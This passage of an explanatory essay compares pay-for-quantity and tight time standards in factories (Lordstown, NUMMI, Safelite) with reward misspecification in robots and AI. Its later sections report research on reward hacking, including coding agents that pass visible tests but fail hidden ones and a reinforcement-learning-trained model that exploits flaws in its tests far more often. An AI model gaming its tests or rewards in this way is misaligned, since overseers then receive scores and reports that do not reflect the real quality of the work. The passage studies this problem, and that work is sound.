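pay = 1.2 × questionnaires × (1 − 1.5 × error rate)

A student who entered 50 questionnaires with 4 per cent of the entries wrong would earn 56.4 yuan if checked and 60 if not. The fine is 3.6 yuan in both shifts, but the expected loss is 1.8 yuan a day in the morning and only 0.36 in the afternoon.

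| | Errors, fixed pay | Errors, piece-rate pay | Words a day, fixed pay | Words a day, piece-rate pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |
| A tenth checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |

Under fixed pay, five times as much checking made no difference to errors. Once mistakes cost money, the two shifts' error rates diverged by 0.32 percentage points, or about three words in a thousand, so the effect is real but small. This is the most reliable result here, because all the students were getting more practice over the weeks, which could explain a change in both shifts but not a growing gap between them. The large gap in output is harder to interpret. Heywood and colleagues think that checking without reward discouraged people, but one shift worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, which may explain some of the gap.

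Money was not the only influence on care. Students who found the work meaningful made fewer mistakes and also typed more.

### The shoe company that gave up piece rates

Checking work costs money, and some employers have decided that piece-rate pay is not worth the expense. Freeman and Kleiner (1998), in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, studied a company that switched to hourly pay while cheap imports were driving its competitors out of business. Productivity fell, but the company spent less on insurance against work injuries, inventory, monitoring and hourly wages, and it could introduce new styles more easily. Overall, these gains outweighed the fall in productivity. Heywood and colleagues, citing the later journal article, say that quality also improved.

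The saving on insurance fits the evidence that piece-rate pay leads to injuries. The saving on stock also makes sense, since a worker on piece rates earns more by stitching more uppers, even when the next worker already has a pile of them. None of these costs would have shown up in a count of shoes per worker.

But the company also moved to continuous flow production, in which shoes pass from one operation to the next without piling up, and began rotating workers between jobs. *Productivity down, costs down?* (2005), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' note on the article, points out that such changes in pay often come as part of a larger package of changes. Some of the gain also came from lower hourly pay, which raises profit without improving how the work gets done. The case shows that a factory can become less productive and more profitable, but not how much of the gain came from dropping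 piece rates.

### Windscreens, trees and envelopes

Other employers have paid by the piece and kept their quality. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece-rate pay, at about $20 a window with a guaranteed minimum. Individual fitters installed about 20 per cent more glass than before. Total output per worker rose by 36 per cent, partly because faster fitters joined or stayed. Lazear (2000) put the total rise at 44 per cent.

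A badly fitted windscreen usually breaks soon afterwards, and Safelite knows who fitted it. That fitter has to replace it in his own time and buy the new glass before he can take another paid job. Safelite's second method is to give the repair, unpaid, to a random colleague in the same shop. Colleagues soon tire of this and press the culprit to improve or leave.

This arrangement is clever, but Lazear's 1996 paper gives no defect rates, though Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite the 2000 version as finding comparable quality. The arrangement also works only for faults that appear quickly. If a poor seal held for three years and then failed in a crash, the fitter would probably not be billed.

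The fitters may not have needed to rush in any case. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan) quotes the chief executive, John Barlow, as saying that fitting a windscreen took an hour, excluding travel, but that fitters spent only two and a half hours of an eight-hour day doing it, and asking what they did with the rest. Average output rose from 2.69 windows a day to 3.23. On Barlow's figures, that is about half an hour's extra work a day, which a fitter could do without rushing any job.

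Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, ran an experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. Nine men planted for a total of 120 worker-days, half on piece rates and half on a fixed wage, in random order and on similar ground. They averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on the fixed wage. The firm monitored planting quality and found no difference. Shearer reports this in one sentence without figures, but the same person monitored the men under both kinds of pay. Planting firms in the province usually have about one monitor for every ten planters. Monitoring matters because a badly planted seedling may take months to die, long after the planter has been paid. The men normally worked on piece rates, so they may have kept their usual habits on the fixed-wage days, which would hide a difference in quality.

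In the experiment by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, quality was higher among workers paid partly for quantity. The researchers hired 66 temporary workers in Chicago to pack fundraising letters and record the addresses, paying some $9 an hour and the rest $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope. The workers with the envelope bonus made 0.20 recording errors per envelope, compared with 0.49 for those paid only by the hour. The bonus group also made far fewer critical errors, such as putting a letter to one household in an envelope addressed to another. That result is fragile, because the spread of the figures is about what would appear if one worker paid only by the hour had made critical errors on nearly every envelope.

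Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers took the pay as a sign that a manager who bothered to count envelopes could probably check them too, so it was safer to be careful. To test this, they had students play managers and workers in a laboratory, where some managers could detect poor work and others could not. When a computer chose the pay scheme at random, workers on piece rates delivered lower quality than those on flat pay. When the managers chose, those who could detect poor work mostly picked piece rates, and the workers responded with higher quality. The payment for quantity was the same in both versions, but workers could infer something about their manager from it only when the manager had chosen it.

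Gratitude for better pay is a less likely explanation, because other temporary workers who got $18 an hour did hardly any better than those on $9. But the piece rate in the envelope experiment did not make workers faster. Those on it packed 13 envelopes an hour and the others 14, a difference that could easily be chance, so the experiment shows little about what happens to quality when people speed up. The workers were also new and stayed for only two days, whereas regular staff, like those in Fujian, have time to learn how rarely anyone checks their work.

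### When does quality fall?

Quality seems to have depended on someone seeing the work, or on the worker expecting to be penalized for doing it badly. Two other studies that Hong and colleagues describe support this. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Fujian factories, managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. In the other study, an economics journal paid referees for sending in their reports on time. Their recommendations, which the editor read knowing who had written them, got no worse, but their anonymous comments to authors got slightly shorter.

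The visible part of quality can also stay the same while another part gets worse. In *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, Silverman and Perekoppi compared technicians at a home-services company. Those on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. A company that tracked only defects would have concluded that the faster work was just as good.

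These results suggest that pay for quantity lowers quality when good work takes extra time or effort, nobody sees the bad work at the time, and someone other than the worker bears the loss. (The last condition always holds for a robot, which bears no loss for anything it breaks.) This rule fits these studies partly because it comes from them, so it needs a new test. A factory like the hourly ones in Fujian could offer everyone the same bonus, stamp half the workers' pieces with their maker's number, and send any faulty stamped pieces back to their makers for unpaid repair. If the rule is right, defects should rise much less among the workers with stamped pieces, and their output should probably rise less too. The rule is wrong if defects rise equally in both groups even though the workers know about the stamps.

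## Why did tightly timed work break down when conditions changed?

A tight time standard can fail even when workers are careful and earn no bonus for quantity, because the analyst who set it mostly timed ordinary cycles, when the parts fitted, the tools worked and everyone had turned up. When something goes wrong, output depends on slack, meaning spare time, staff or stock that absorbs delays, and on small repairs that workers make without being told to. Tight timing cuts slack by design. It can also reduce the repairs, because a worker with no spare time can't stop to straighten a bent bracket.

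### Why a busy worker falls behind

Take a mechanic who repairs machines as they break down. Her utilisation, u, is the share of her time that she is busy. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of machines out of action, counting the one she is working on, is:

average number of jobs = u / (1 − u)

If utilisation rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the factory gets about a fifth more work from the mechanic, but the number of broken machines rises from 4 to 19.

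The formula follows because, over a long period, the number of broken machines must rise from one level to the next, for example from 3 to 4, as often as it falls back. Breakdowns arrive at u times the rate at which the mechanic can fix them, so these moves balance only if she has 4 broken machines u times as often as she has 3. The same holds at every step, which makes the chance of having none 1 − u and the average number u/(1 − u). She cannot save the unused time from a quiet hour, while an hour with three breakdowns leaves a backlog that only later quiet hours can clear, and at 95 per cent there are few of those.

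The model assumes one mechanic who never hurries or slows down, breakdowns that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and unlimited room for machines to wait. It also assumes that repair times vary, with many short jobs and a few very long ones. If every repair took the same time, the average at 95 per cent utilisation would be about 10 machines instead of 19. If breakdowns also came at regular intervals, no queue would form. High utilisation is therefore harmful only where something varies, and much of assembly-line engineering is meant to prevent variation.

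Cars on an assembly line come at regular intervals and cannot wait, so plain arithmetic is a better guide there. Suppose a new car arrives every 60 seconds and a worker's tasks take 45. A bolt jams and costs him 30 seconds. With 15 seconds to spare on each car, he catches up in two cars. If his tasks take 57 seconds, he needs ten cars, and another jammed bolt in those ten minutes puts him further behind. Three seconds on top of 57 is an allowance of about 5 per cent. It may match the average delay quite well, but delays do not come in equal three-second pieces. (Spare time has other uses too: at Amazon, more flexible time off went with fewer injuries.)

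### Work that no standard lists

In a work-to-rule, employees do exactly what the contract and the written procedures require. They stop doing favours and carry out every check that people normally skip. Production usually slows, and the employer finds it awkward to punish people for obeying its own rules.

If the rules described the whole job, workers who followed them would produce the normal output. The slowdown shows that ordinary production depends on workers bending the rules and adding to them. But it is only a rough measure of how much the rules left out, because some rules are needlessly slow and workers in a dispute will choose the slowest reading of the rest.

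In *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992), Joel Smith, an official of the United Auto Workers, describes how jobs were designed in American car plants. An industrial engineer calculated a job from a manual in his office and gave it to the foreman, who nodded and redesigned it. The worker nodded at the foreman's version, redesigned it again, and used the official method only when the boss walked past. The story shows, as Smith intended, that nobody could control the process. It also shows that workers built the cars by methods they had devised, so the engineer's standard time did not apply to the work they were actually doing.

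Workers could see things the engineer could not, such as the height of a parts rack or the position of a hose. Standards also omitted whole tasks. Lamar Huntzinger, an assembly worker, complained to Adler that his standard left out fetching parts from a storage bin and replacing a broken tool. He still had to do both in whatever time the standard left him.

### Lordstown

General Motors built its Lordstown plant in Ohio in 1966 and converted it in autumn 1970 to make the Vega, a small car intended to compete with Japanese imports. GM then raised the speed of the line from 60 cars an hour to 100 (Herman, 2009, *In the heart of the heart of the country*), which cut each worker's time per car from 60 seconds to 36. The New York Review of Books reported in March 1972 that GM had designed the Vega with simple parts so that an unskilled worker could fit each one in that time.

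More than a year passed between the speeding up of the line and the strike, though short accounts tend to merge the two. During 1971, absenteeism rose and workers began letting cars go by unfinished. In October, a GM division with a reputation for toughness took over the plant, laid off about 300 people and divided their tasks among those who stayed. The number laid off is disputed; Time's *Sabotage at Lordstown?* gave the union's count as 750 or more and management's as half that, from a workforce of over 8,000.

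Even the lowest count of job cuts could matter at that speed. Suppose a worker's tasks filled 34 of the 36 seconds. Removing 300 people out of 8,000 raises the average load by about 4 per cent, to 35.3 seconds, and reduces the spare time from 2 seconds to 0.7. Removing 750 raises the load to 37.5 seconds, and the tasks no longer fit in 36 seconds. The real cuts must have added much more work to some jobs than to others. The president of the union local said of the effect, "You add one more thing and it can kill you."

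The new plant manager replied that Lordstown, like any new factory, had started out overstaffed, and that the extra work was overdue. He may have been partly right, but surplus staff and useful slack look the same on a normal day, so managers cannot distinguish them by timing normal cycles.

Workers filed about 5,000 grievances within a few months. When the plant's lot for 2,000 cars needing repair filled up, GM stopped the line and sent people home without pay. Time put the production lost before the strike at about $40 million. In February 1972, 97 per cent of those voting authorised a strike, and 7,500 workers stayed out for three weeks, according to LaborPress. They mostly won traditional concessions, writes Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), although many of their complaints had been about petty tyranny by foremen and the mechanised work itself.

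The defects are weaker evidence against tight timing than they first appear, because some of the damage was probably deliberate. Time's list includes loose and missing bolts, which a rushed worker might leave, but also slit upholstery, cut ignition wires and keys snapped off in the locks of car boots. Hurrying would not explain a slit seat, and no record separates the deliberate damage from the rest. Workers also had less reason to do unlisted work such as reporting faults. Some told reporters that the foremen and the plant's optical scanners had missed or ignored faults they had pointed out.

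### NUMMI

GM closed another troubled plant, in Fremont, California, in 1982. It reopened two years later as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture in which Toyota controlled production. About 85 per cent of the workers came from the old plant, and the same union represented them. Adler interviewed managers, workers and union officials there, and in 1993 he presented his argument to a wider audience in a *Harvard Business Review* article, "Time-and-Motion Regained".

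Timing was stricter at NUMMI than it had been under GM. One manager called the system "the intelligent interpretation and application of Taylor's time and motion studies". The difference was that team members learned to analyse jobs and timed one another. GM had employed 82 industrial engineers at Fremont, while NUMMI had none in charge of methods. NUMMI did not let workers run between stations, because it wanted a pace they could keep up for years. The team broke the best performance into small parts, tried to improve each one and compared the result with the other shift's method. Everyone then followed the agreed version to the second until the teams revised it.

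| | GM-Fremont | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Work in a 60-second cycle | about 45 seconds | about 57 seconds |
| Production workers' hours per car | 24.2 | 16.3 |
| Absenteeism | 20–25% | 3–4% |
| Grievances | over 700 unresolved at closure | about 30 filed in four years |

The hours per car are adjusted for differences in automation, car size and options, and they leave out some departments, such as stamping.

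Working 57 seconds of each minute instead of 45 raises utilisation from 75 to 95 per cent. In the queue model, that increases the average number of jobs from 3 to 19, so NUMMI should have coped much worse with trouble than GM-Fremont did. Adler's account suggests two reasons why it did not. First, Toyota had removed much of the variation by using a car that was easy to build, a production schedule fixed for months and a single method for each job. Second, the plant kept its slack in a different place.

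A worker who saw a problem pulled a cord, and the team leader came to help. The line stopped unless they fixed the problem and pulled the cord again before the next car was due. Workers in final assembly pulled the cord about 100 times a day, and the line was stopped for around 30 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or roughly 6 per cent. The plant took 12 seconds of slack out of each worker's minute and gave some of it back as stoppages and as a team leader with time to help. Shared slack is more useful than private slack, because a worker with three idle seconds cannot give them to a colleague who needs thirty. At Lordstown, the line also stopped for defects, but only after 2,000 faulty cars had filled the repair lot.

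NUMMI adapted faster too. One of its managers said the plant could change line speed in four to six weeks, compared with six months to a year at a traditional plant. In 1987, when sales disappointed, the company cut production three times, by 8, 8 and 18 per cent. It had a policy against layoffs, so a worker who suggested a quicker method would not put a colleague out of work.

NUMMI's critics thought the pace was too fast. Bob Silva, a team leader from the union's opposition caucus, said that supervisors sometimes restarted the line without asking why anyone had pulled the cord. Adler's later interviews suggest this was temporary. Silva also objected that young workers on the night shift set times that older people could not match, a complaint similar to the one about Taylor's first-class men. Carlos Romero refused to report his spare seconds because he thought management would only fill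 them with more work. Huntzinger estimated that nearly half the jobs never rotated, although rotation was supposed to spread the strain.

Two outside critics, Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, called the system "management by stress". They pointed out that NUMMI kept no regular replacements, so the team leader usually filled in for anyone who was absent. On those days, the team lost its shared slack because the leader was no longer free to help when something went wrong. Silva thought the real test would come when demand picked up, which is a fair point because the plant had spent much of its early life slowing down.

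A reply in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* accused Adler and his co-author Robert Cole of treating "revamped and intensified Taylorism" as the only way to organise learning in this kind of production. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, teams at the rival model, Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, assembled whole cars in work cycles of up to 3.5 hours. In a cycle that long, a worker can make up a 30-second delay at almost any point.

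Workers' fear of another closure could also explain NUMMI's results. About 40 per cent of those who lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and several told Adler about this fear. George Nano, chair of the union's bargaining committee, answered that plenty of other plants had closed without any such improvement, because their managers had not changed. Adler lists only sixteen interviewees, and NUMMI's management reviewed the first interviews before publication, though it asked for no changes. But Adler did seek out the plant's opponents, and even they preferred NUMMI to GM-Fremont.

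Comparing Lordstown with NUMMI proves little by itself, because they were over a decade apart and differed in line speed and in the age of their workers. Comparing the Fremont plant before and after Toyota's changes is more useful, because most of the workers were the same. Their work became more tightly timed, yet grievances and absences fell, so tight timing cannot be the whole explanation for Lordstown. It seems to do most damage when workers have no say in the time, cannot stop the line, and lose out by being honest about spare seconds. Toyota changed all three conditions at once, so we cannot tell from Fremont which mattered most.

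### The part of the contract nobody writes

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a robot's reward has the same gaps as an employment contract, for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, writing terms for all of them costs too much, and courts cannot enforce terms about things they cannot verify. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

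Their main example is a person paid for each box she carries across a room. When a vase stands in her way, she walks round it. Her contract does not mention vases, but she understands it to include an implied term against breaking things. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such background to draw on, so it ignores the vase and in effect always works to rule, though not in protest.

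A fixed penalty for broken vases would not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, so nobody cares about the vase. They also imagine that the vase may be sacred to those same people. They think writing a community's norms into a robot is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and conjecture that a robot will instead need some way to consult norms outside its reward, as the box carrier does.

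People can fill the gaps in a contract, but they do not always choose to. At Lordstown, workers who knew what a finished car looked like let unfinished ones go by. A robot will not withhold work out of resentment, but it also will not do work its designer left unspecified, except what its policy has learned by imitation, in situations like those demonstrated.

### How robots cope with a surprise

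Recent tests suggest that this range of situations can be narrow. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Retrieve to Act* (2026) tested one of these, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, on ten simulated household tasks, varying conditions such as the arm's starting position, the camera, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. The robot succeeded 82 per cent of the time when the arm started 0.1 radians from its usual position, but 11 per cent of the time when it started 0.5 radians away. The 0.5 radians is a combined figure for all the joints, so if the error were evenly spread, each joint of a seven-joint arm would be only about 11 degrees out, a difference that a person starting the same job would hardly notice.

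A retrieval system that supplied the robot with suitable stored movements raised success by 56 percentage points when the starting position varied, and by 21 when the camera did. It helped less with changes in wording or layout. On one task, putting soup and cheese in a basket, it lowered success by 27 points when the wording changed. So a robot can learn to recover from a disturbance, but each remedy tends to work for only some kinds of disturbance.

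These policies break down partly because they usually commit to a "chunk" of several movements at a time. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes how, if something shifts partway through, the rest of the chunk may still look plausible while taking the arm somewhere risky. It adds a separate monitor that watches the recent images and movements and prompts the policy to correct itself. *RoboHarness* (2026) adds the ability to go back a step and try again. With it, every model tested succeeded more than 87 per cent of the time on tasks chosen because their execution is fragile, although success rates on them were already fairly high.

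*Imagining Recovery* (2026) tested a method for recovering from disturbances in the middle of a task. When the researchers physically disturbed a simulated arm's work, the method improved success whenever the disturbance came, and the timing made little difference. But in those tests, the simulator put objects back in place without the arm moving them. The results therefore show that the method can choose a sensible recovery, but they are weaker evidence that an arm could carry it out. In separate simulated tests, where the instruction changed partway through the task, the arm did move the objects back itself.

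### Does speed leave less room for recovery?

*Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) provides the most careful evidence on speed. In the study, a simulated humanoid picked up a small parcel, turned it and slid it into an opening with 10 millimetres to spare on each side. The expert was a hand-written program, and a learned policy imitated it from 297 successful demonstrations at speeds from half to double the normal speed. The expert and the policy then each made 100 attempts at every speed, from the same slightly varied starting positions.

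| Speed after pick-up | Expert | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 99% | 91% |
| Double | 84% | 53% |

The two robots would have looked equally good in a test at normal speed. The learned policy did worse at double speed, even though its demonstrations included that speed. Tripling the number of demonstrations from about 100 raised its success rate from 44 to 100 per cent at normal speed, but only from 44 to 53 per cent at double speed.

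Of the learned policy's 47 failures at double speed, 45 were parcels misaligned or jammed at the opening, where the task allows least error. The arm's joints were moving at only about a tenth of their maximum speed. But the faster schedule halved the pauses before and during insertion, which had given the hand and parcel time to settle. Shortening these pauses could explain some of the failures, much as losing the spare seconds in a cycle makes a worker fall behind, but the experiment did not vary them separately. When the expert's movements took over after the learned policy had picked up the parcel, success rose only to 64 per cent, compared with 95 after the expert's own pick-up, so some of the trouble may have started with the way the hand held the parcel. Enwerem and colleagues leave the cause open and note that they tested only one task, in simulation.

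Results on real robots point the same way, but less firmly. *RePace* (2026) tested a robot arm on three tasks, including stacking cups, with 32 attempts at each. At the original speed, the arm succeeded in 69 of the 96 attempts. With every part of the movement sped up equally, it succeeded in 61, a difference that could easily be chance. With the parts sped up selectively, it succeeded in 65 and finished sooner on every task. If that ordering holds up in larger trials, then where in the task the time is saved matters, as it did at NUMMI.

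Slowing a robot down can also make it fail. *FreeSpeed* (2026) found that running real robots well below their trained speed could substantially reduce success, and the learned policy in the parcel experiment did 16 points worse than the expert at half speed. Some failures that seem to come from speeding up may therefore come from leaving the conditions the robot was trained in. Even *SpeedTuning* (2026), whose method makes robots more than 2.4 times faster, calls the link between speed and success underexplored.

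Speed may even help a robot recover by leaving time for another attempt after a failure. Many tests have a time limit, and *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) warns that under such a limit, going faster can raise the success rate by itself. None of these experiments pushed the same robot in the same way at several speeds, which would help separate the two effects. If speed leaves less room for recovery, the push should lower the success rate more at higher speeds, even with no time limit on retries.

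## Why does pursuing a partial measure harm what it leaves out?

A score that omits a cost can still be a good guide for a while. Suppose a robot arm moves parcels at speed v, and each unit of speed earns its owner one unit of value. Speed also damages parcels, and the damage grows with the square of the speed, as the energy of a knock does. Nobody measures the damage. The true value of the work is:

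value = v − 0.25v²

At a speed of 1 the value is 0.75, and at 2 it reaches its maximum of 1. Above 2, going faster adds more damage than benefit. The value falls to 0.75 at 3, 0 at 4, and −1.25 at 5, where the owner would do better to switch the arm off.

If training rewards v alone, each extra unit of speed adds the same reward, so the arm will learn to move as fast as it can. An arm with a top speed of 2 does the job perfectly, but one with a top speed of 5 earns two and a half times the reward and loses its owner money. An engineer who had tested the reward on the slower arm would have found that more reward always meant more value.

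Including the damage in the reward helps only if its weight is about right. With half the true weight, the reward is v − 0.125v², which peaks at a speed of 4, where the work is worth nothing. With double the true weight, the reward peaks at a speed of 1, where the work is still worth 0.75. In this example, overestimating the damage reduces the value of the work much less than underestimating it by the same factor.

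The example's conclusion follows from its assumptions, because a loss that grows with the square of the speed must eventually exceed a gain that grows in proportion to the speed. Whether real jobs behave like this depends on why the unmeasured part of the work gets worse.

### Two tasks and one bonus

One reason, in a workplace, is that workers have limited attention. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the model behind the factory experiments on bonuses and defects. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output well and workers would respond to a bonus.

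In their model, a worker divides her attention between tasks, and the more she gives to one, the more tiring it is to attend to another. She does some work without a bonus because, up to a point, she doesn't mind working. Suppose a packer willingly gives eight hours of attention a day for a fixed wage and doesn't care how she splits it between filling boxes and padding them. Unpadded boxes arrive broken, so suppose a day's work is worth the hours of filling multiplied by the hours of padding. Her employer asks for four hours of each, which makes the day's work worth 4 × 4 = 16.

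Suppose the employer now adds a bonus for each box the worker fills. Padding the boxes earns her no bonus, so she stops doing it. She may work ten hours to earn more, but the day's value is her hours of filling multiplied by her hours of padding, which is now 10 × 0 = 0. A tiny bonus stops the padding just as a large one would, because she had no preference between the tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this more generally. If the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same attention, the best bonus for the measured task is zero, even for a worker who does not mind an uncertain income. They use the result to explain why contracts for renovating a house seldom reward finishing on time. Delays are easy to measure and unpleasant for the homeowner, but a builder rushing to meet a deadline can save time by being less courteous and less careful about details. Contracts for commercial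 buildings often do reward punctuality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because the work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify its quality and check it.

The bonus can be above zero when the tasks compete less completely. If the measured task can be measured without error, their formula comes down to:

best pay per unit = value of one more unit of measured work − value of the unmeasured work it displaces

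If one more filled box is worth 5 and displaces padding worth 3, the employer should pay a bonus of 2 for it. If it displaces padding worth 6, he should pay no bonus. If one task makes the other easier, the last term changes sign and he should pay more than 5. Under this model, bonuses can be worthwhile, but the right amount depends on what the measured work displaces.

An employer can also protect the unmeasured task without changing the bonus, by forbidding activities that compete with it or by giving hard-to-measure tasks to a different worker. In slides on incentives, Holmstrom (2018) associates ordinary employment with weak incentives, many constraints and close monitoring of how people work. Contracting has strong incentives, few constraints and close monitoring of the result in his comparison.

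Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. They prove that a trained system with limited resources will put too little effort into any quality that its evaluation leaves out, and they present their axioms as undeniable to any researcher in the field. But the proof also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on that quality. This rules out cases where care over one part of a job improves another, so the result is less inevitable than they suggest.

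The advice to pay nothing does not carry over directly either. The packer on a fixed wage pads boxes because she is willing to work and do as she is asked, whereas an untrained arm with no reward will only twitch. The nearest equivalent is probably an arm that first learns some care by imitating people and is then lightly trained on a reward.

### How bad can it get?

Unlike the packer, a training program does not get tired. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective mentions only some of the attributes people value, such as filled boxes, unbroken glasses and a clear floor. They prove that for any level of value, however low, the robot will eventually end up at or below it, provided that an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer chose to measure and whatever method the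 robot uses to optimise.

The theorem needs several assumptions. One is that all the attributes draw on limited resources, so that once the robot has used up any spare capacity, it can only get more of one attribute by giving up some of another. Without this limit, it could keep filling boxes forever without affecting the glasses. Another assumption is that people always prefer more of every attribute, since losing something nobody wanted would do no harm. The robot must also keep going until the measured attributes are as high as they can get. If it stops early, things may still be improving.

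The most technical assumption is that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much must be compact, which here means it does not stretch to infinity.) If one more filled box always made up exactly for one more broken glass, the robot could swap glasses for boxes without end and leave people no worse off, and the theorem would not apply. In practice, the thousandth box is usually worth less than the first, while the last unbroken glass is worth more than the others, so the swaps eventually make people worse off.

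Finally, the missing attribute must be able to fall a long way for the harm to be severe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a video recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, the service ends up with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The missing attributes have fallen as far as they can, consistent with the theorem, but the loss is less than a third of the best total. The loss could be unlimited only if variety or well-being could fall far below zero.

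This matters for a robot because the things missing from its reward differ greatly in how badly they can go wrong. If the robot breaks a cheap cup, the owner at worst has to buy another, but an injury to the person holding it can far outweigh the value of the robot's work.

### A waist at 45 degrees

In that theorem, the robot gives up the unmeasured attribute to gain something else. The gain can be trivial. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk over rough ground. Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist, following settings from another robot that turns at the hips. The trained humanoid held its waist at +45 degrees, the limit of the joint, on every step.

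The logs showed no sign of a problem. The twisted policy had an average reward of 27.4 and a fall rate of 2.8 per cent, compared with 25.7 and 5.3 per cent for a corrected policy, so a developer choosing between them on those figures would have picked the twisted one.

Bora's explanation is simple. When the reward has no term for a joint, the joint's angle depends on whatever small effects it has on everything else, such as balance. If twisting further always helps a little, the best angle is the furthest one, even if the help is tiny. Write q for the angle in radians, a for the gain from each radian of twist, and μ for the weight of a penalty on the square of the angle:

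effect of the waist on reward = aq − μq²

Without the penalty, the waist turns to its limit for any a above zero. The penalty changes the best angle to a/2μ, or the limit if that is smaller. If a and μ are both 1, the waist settles at half a radian, or 29 degrees, which is short of the limit but still badly twisted. Bringing the angle under 5 degrees would take a μ of about 6. If the small effects canceled out near the middle, the waist would stay there without any penalty.

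This result comes from one author, one simulated robot and a single training seed. The two rewards may not be comparable, since a term for the waist changes the sum. Whether the twist was a harm is also debatable, because the twisted humanoid fell about half as often. Any harm would presumably show up in things Bora did not report, such as wear on a joint that always pushes against its stop, or trouble turning further to that side.

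*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a case in which the harm is much clearer. Language models wrote rewards for simulated robots, one of which had to scratch a patient's itch. That robot earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It also scored badly on a separate measure of patients' preferences.

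Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had predicted this kind of result. He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimising it will often set the others to extreme values. A reply, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that this is not obviously true. If the measured variables only have to reach plausible values, instead of the highest possible ones, the others may have no reason to go to extremes. In the parcel example, a reward that paid for speed only up to 2 would give the arm no reason to go at 5. (The reply's title, though, counts holding a quantity steady among the dangerous kinds of optimisation.)

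### Do more capable systems do more harm?

The parcel example implies that a more capable machine does worse under the same flawed reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game) and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. Under five of the nine rewards, larger networks scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

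One traffic simulation was meant to keep journeys short, but its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let their cars merge onto a motorway, which slowed everyone else slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Suppose 19 cars are doing 100 km/h and one is waiting to join. The average speed is 95 km/h if that car waits forever, but 90 km/h if it joins and all 20 travel at 90. The reward is therefore higher when the car stays on the slip road, even though its journey never ends.

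According to Pan and colleagues, four of the five rewards that used the wrong quantity or measured too little of the road did harm as networks grew. Only one of the four that gave the right quantities the wrong weights did, though another did harm with longer training. This suggests that leaving something out is worse than misjudging its weight, but nine hand-made cases are too few to be sure. One of the five harms is also debatable, because the larger networks lowered the health risk of a simulated patient with diabetes by giving more insulin. This counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues treated saving money as the patient's true aim.

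Pan and colleagues treated larger networks and longer training as two forms of what they called optimisation power. Later work on language models suggests that ability and pressure can have opposite effects. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, and the stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores.

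Pan and colleagues found the reverse, probably because their networks learned only from the reward, while a capable coding agent can read the specification and build what it describes. Part of the gap may also come from ordinary bad programming, which stronger models do less of. But greater ability did not remove the gap, and neither did more attempts to raise the visible score, which sometimes widened it.

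More training on a score can make a model exploit flaws in its tests more often, even within one family of models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tests 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 per cent. The survey treats the comparison as suggestive and draws no general conclusion about model size. So although a robot that could understand an instruction such as "don't break anything" might do less harm as it became more capable, further training on speed alone could undo that improvement.

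### When does leaving something out do no harm?

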